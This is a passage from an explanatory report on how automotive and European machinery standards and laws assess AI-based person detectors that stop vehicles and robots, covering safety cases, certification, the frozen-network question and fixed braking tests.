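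SMIRK would probably have passed too. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report when a system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, and SMIRK did not meet them for the construction worker. But Borg and colleagues believed that SMIRK met every requirement, so they would have had nothing to report. UL 4600's audit checks completeness and traceability, and the tables would have passed.

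Koopman replies that the standard restricts how a company describes its safety, and that following those rules makes the description believable. The industry had not settled on a technology when UL 4600 appeared, so fixed tests would have been premature. This is a good reason not to prescribe sensors or networks, but a weaker reason not to limit harm, because a limit on dangerous failures per hour applies to any technology. Machine builders have used such limits for years. The right miss rate depends on how often people appear, so a universal one would be a mistake. But both documents could have required manufacturers to state a rate of dangerous failures and derive the miss rate from it.

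Another reply is that the documents never claimed to do more. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The prompt lists catch omissions, which are common in the history of missed pedestrians. Uber's system, for example, had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The lists are less useful for catching a bad inference from complete evidence.

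The indicators are the best answer because they test the argument against events instead of a checklist. If SMIRK had run in real cars and its makers had counted braking failures by type of clothing, they would have found the problem with the construction worker, but only after the cars had failed to brake for about 1 in 11 of the construction workers in their path. Indicators therefore limit how long a weak argument lasts but do not prevent it from putting people at risk.

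Who reads a safety case probably matters more than which document it follows. Outsiders can find SMIRK's flaw because Borg and colleagues published their tables. UL 4600 lets a company keep its safety case private and appoint one of its own employees as the assessor, so people with a reason to look for a similar flaw in a commercial vehicle might never get the chance. An outside assessor allowed to see and recalculate the results for each group of people would address the criticism better than longer lists would.

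ISO has started to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with a full international standard. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* for definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* for general requirements. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Work on two supporting reports began in June 2026. One will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to further automotive examples, and the other is DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. If the DIN report advises against using mean average precision as the pass mark for a safety function, assessors will have a published reason to reject that use.

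## What machinery standards and European law require

ISO/PAS 8800 does not apply to factories, and UL 4600 is a poor fit for a fixed robot arm. The maker of a learned stop function for a factory, farm or warehouse has one published technical report on AI in safety functions, a set of drafts that will turn that report into requirements, and a European machinery law that takes effect in January 2027. None of them sets a maximum miss rate. The law specifies who must check the detector, but people disagree about whether that provision covers a network that has stopped learning.

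### Levels of use and classes of technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts these uses into levels by how much influence the AI has on the safety function.

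| Usage level | What the AI does | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | works inside the safety function and can make its decisions | the learned detector orders the stop |
| A2 | works inside the safety system but cannot make those decisions | a network that looks for signs of a failing camera |
| B1 | helps to develop the safety function and can make decisions about it | a tool that writes the controller's stop rule |
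| B2 | helps to develop the safety function without deciding anything | a tool that suggests test scenes to an engineer |
| C | stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | a planning program that steers the arm towards people, so that the scanner has to stop it more often |
| D | stays outside and cannot affect it | a network that counts finished parts on its own computer |

If the laser scanner stops the arm and the detector only adjusts the arm's speed, the detector is at level C, because when it misses a person, the scanner has to stop the arm from full speed. A detector that can cancel the scanner's stops is at level A1, even if its designers think of it as a filter for false stops.

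TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the component, as they might be for a small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line. In Class II, they are not enough, but developers can use other methods to show that the component has the properties it needs. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient.

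A person detector cannot be in Class I, because nobody can write its full specification. Whether it is in Class II or III seems to depend on the cell as much as on the network. If the scanner can also stop the arm, the detector is allowed to miss 1 in 500 of the people whom the scanner misses. A few days of staged entries can test that, so the network could reasonably count as Class II. If the detector works alone, a direct test takes 342 years in one cell and nobody has a convincing substitute, so the same network could reasonably count as Class III.

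Committees are now writing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements on properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, for use with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, leaving at least one more vote before publication. Until the series appears, a maker who wants a number has to use the IEC rule for sensors, whose new version is now also a draft European standard.

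### Who has to assess the detector

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. For most machines, manufacturers assess their own product and declare that it conforms. For six categories in Part A of Annex I, a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation approved by a national government, has to assess the product.

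Four of the six categories are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, according to the European Parliament. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the other two. Item 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 6 covers machines with such systems built in. A company that sells a finished person detector would look at item 5, and a robot maker that trains its own detector and builds it into the cell would look at item 6. The regulation's definition of a safety component includes software, so a detector sold as a program counts as one.

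For item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps the work manageable, but it leaves out the facts that determine whether the detector's miss rate is low enough. The same detector would have more dangerous failures if people entered the cell 10 times an hour instead of 5, or if a stack of pallets blocked a camera. The robot maker still has to assess these conditions, but for an ordinary robot no outsider has to check that assessment.

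Certificates last at most five years from the date of issue. If a notified body issues one before 20 January 2027, the manufacturer loses part of that period because it cannot use the certificate until that day. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) clarified that certificates under the old directive remain valid until they expire. If the new AI requirements apply to the product, the manufacturer also needs a supplementary certificate for them.

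The regulation sets specific technical requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and space, let people correct it at any time, and record data about their safety decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. In the robot cell, a year's log would cover about 43,800 entries by people. Whenever the detector missed someone, the log would record the cell as empty, so an inspector would also need the scanner's records.

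### Whether a frozen network counts

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Most person detectors learn only during training, after which their developers freeze the network.

On the narrow reading, Part A covers only systems that keep learning while in use, which excludes frozen networks. The wording of Annex III, as IBF Solutions quotes it, favours this reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and a frozen network has no such evolution.

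The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading because the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, and freezing the network does not make that behaviour easier to predict. Its example is a factory monitoring system that uses a pre-trained network to detect anomalies. Intertek sells AI assessments and would gain business if regulators agreed, but the argument has other support. When the Commission proposed the law, one of its concerns was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product went on sale, and a frozen detector raises the same concern. The narrow reading would also leave the two categories nearly empty, since hardly anyone would let a safety function keep learning while the machine is running.

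That last point is weaker than it looks, because legislators sometimes write rules for products they expect and fear. On balance, the broad reading fits the law's purpose better than the narrow one but is further from its wording.

Updates make it harder to decide whether a detector is self-evolving. A manufacturer might freeze its network but send every cell a retrained version each quarter. The detector would never learn on the factory floor, but its behaviour would change with each update, as the manufacturer intended from the start. "Partially self-evolving" could describe this quite well.

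Official guidance has not settled the question. A group is drafting a chapter on AI-powered safety functions for the Commission's planned guide to the regulation. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" among the drafters, so the group's leader wrote a base text for everyone to comment on. By October they still had not agreed, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. On 5 November the Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The AI chapter will not be binding when it appears, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the Commission explained at its *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

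Four industry associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, cited the uncertainty when they asked for the AI provisions to be delayed by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that assessment by a notified body is crucial for the safe operation of such machines. IBF Solutions reports that the associations dropped the request without explanation in their next paper, in early 2026.

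The answer matters less for detectors sold separately. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation covers AI yet, and the Commission told its expert group in 2025 that late standards do not exempt anyone from outside assessment. For now, a separately sold detector therefore needs assessment by a notified body on either reading.

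A detector that a robot maker trains and builds into its own cell is different, because ordinary industrial robots are in neither part of the list. On the broad reading, a notified body has to examine the detector, but on the narrow reading the robot maker can approve it alone. If a maker relies on the narrow reading and is wrong, it has sold machines without a compulsory certificate, and the authorities can order them off the market. Planning for a notified body is the safer choice, and it also means that someone outside the company reads the safety case.

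### Machinery moves within the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Under Section A, the Act's requirements apply alongside those of the product law. Under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law itself has to contain the AI requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B because the AI Act and the machinery law might otherwise overlap.

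The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The requirements must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

| Period | What a learned safety component has to meet |
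|---|---|
| until 19 January 2027 | the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 20 January 2027 to 1 August 2028 | the Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| from 2 August 2028 at the latest | the Machinery Regulation with the added AI requirements |

For a little over 18 months, a maker may therefore have to satisfy a notified body without detailed legal rules on matters such as the quality of training data. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces a provision meant to help. Until the Machinery Regulation has harmonised standards for high-risk AI, a system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards counts as meeting the AI requirements for machinery. But the AI Act's standards are late too, which is one reason legislators postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

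Worker-safety advocates dislike the change. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls it "so concerning" because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, is less critical. It gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of what the change affects, and explains that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, though the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A single assessment by people who know machines could well be better than two separate ones, but the added requirements may be vaguer than the originals, and nobody can judge that until the Commission publishes a draft.

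The frozen-network question matters for the AI Act too, because an AI system in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. If the narrow reading is right, a frozen detector inside an ordinary robot doesn't need one, so it may escape the 2028 requirements as well. Article 6(1) still applies to machinery after the move. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on it, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) are meant to include practical examples, but the draft predates the move.

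The 2026 regulation also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems that serve only convenience or performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose the robot cell's detector only slows the arm, and the scanner's field is deep enough for a stop from full speed. If the detector misses a person whom the scanner detects, the arm still stops in time, and the builder can argue that the detector serves productivity. If the builder later makes the field 0.4 metres shallower, relying on the detector to slow the arm, a miss can injure someone, and the same software becomes a safety component.

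Even the 2028 requirements will probably not specify a maximum miss rate. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. A maker could truthfully declare a 1% miss rate per frame for a detector that never detects one worker in a hundred.

### The first certificate and the many assistants

At least one learned person detector already has a safety integrity rating. In April 2025 the Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had been certified at SIL 1 under EN 61508, the general functional safety standard. Invanta calls it the first camera sensor of its kind in the world to achieve this. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it stops the machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator. *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích*,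 an article in the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník, names TÜV as the certifier. It describes a robot that slows when somebody enters an orange zone and stops when they enter a red one, and says the sensor can tell people from trolleys.

SIL 1 allows up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours, ten times the robot cell's limit, so NeuraSafe could not be the only device that stops the arm there. If the rating covered misses, a detector at the SIL 1 limit could miss 2 of every million entries, assuming 5 entries an hour. Invanta's announcement gives no miss rate or operational design domain. A buyer should ask for both, and ask whether the rating covers misses or only hardware and software faults. German accident insurers raised the same question about light barriers more than ten years ago. Technický týdeník concludes that workplaces guarded by the sensor can count as truly safe, but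 a SIL 1 rating cannot support that conclusion.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor precisely describes the function it covers, which is to detect persons, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone and then switch to a safe state, at PL d. A technician can check the size with a test piece. The description for a learned detector would be much longer because it would have to name the people, postures, clothing and lighting.

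Most makers of learned detectors avoid the problem by selling them as assistance systems. SICK, which also makes certified scanners, offers the Visionary AI-Assist for outdoor machines. It combines a 3D camera, the Visionary-B Two, with AI software that recognises people, according to New Equipment Digest's *Visionary AI-Assist Sensor Enables Precise Outdoor Detection of People and Objects* (2025). SICK markets it as an "on-site safety assistant" for collision avoidance and operator assistance (*VISIONARY A-ASSIST*). SICK's operating instructions for the camera prohibit its use as a safety component.

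Other product descriptions mix the two vocabularies. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* presents an AI camera that detects people and can control a vehicle's braking. Its list of safety functions includes communication rated ASIL B, the second-lowest of four grades on the car industry's scale, but gives no rating for the detection itself. A well-protected link ensures that a "no person" message arrives unaltered, but not that the message is correct. IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* describes ifm's person-detecting camera as a collision warning but also says that a municipal vehicle "can stop reliably". The Agritechnica trade fair lists another camera for mobile machinery as an "advanced assistance system" for detecting people in safety-critical areas.

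These labels make sense when a driver is watching. If the assistant misses someone, the driver can still brake, so the vehicle is no less safe than it would be without the assistant, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A robot cell has no driver, and a builder who installed an assistance camera there as the only means of stopping the arm would be using it for a purpose its maker has ruled out. The label would be no defence, because the consequences of the component failing also matter under European law.

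Certified learned detectors are probably still rare. In April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies told the Commission's expert group that AI-based safety systems "do not appear to be employed in many machines". He offered this as a possible reason why he knew of no machinery committee working on AI.

### A fixed test instead of an argument

The United States chose another method for cars. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule that requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians, in daylight and in darkness. Testers drive the car towards a mannequin on a track, and the car has to avoid it completely. They also check for false stops by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and it must not brake hard for either.

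The rule as issued gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, challenged it in court in January 2025, so its details could still change before any car has to meet them.

A test like this requires no safety case and no judgement about whether the network is frozen. It is the same for every manufacturer, and anyone with a track and a mannequin can repeat it. Several rounds of review missed that SMIRK would have failed to brake for about 1 in 11 construction workers. Twenty approaches to a mannequin dressed as a construction worker would have had about an 85% chance of exposing the problem.

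A car that fails to brake for 1 pedestrian in 100 would still pass 20 test approaches about 82% of the time. The test also covers only the clothing and lighting the rule specifies. Testing with a plainly dressed mannequin would not have revealed that the insurance institute's Honda did not respond to reflective strips. Once manufacturers know exactly what the mannequin looks like, they can also train their networks on it.

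Machinery law could combine a fixed test with a safety case. A notified body might require 100 staged entries by crouching people, 100 by people carrying large boxes and 100 by people in protective suits, and reject any detector that misses one. A detector that misses 3% of crouching people would fail the first part about 95% of the time. One that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass that part about nine times out of ten, but its miss rate would still be far too high for a detector working alone, so the builder would also need the rest of the safety case. Makers of laser scanners have used fixed tests for decades, with a cylinder in place of a leg. A fixed test for learned detectors would first need agreement on which people to include, and they would then have to change often enough that nobody could train for the test.
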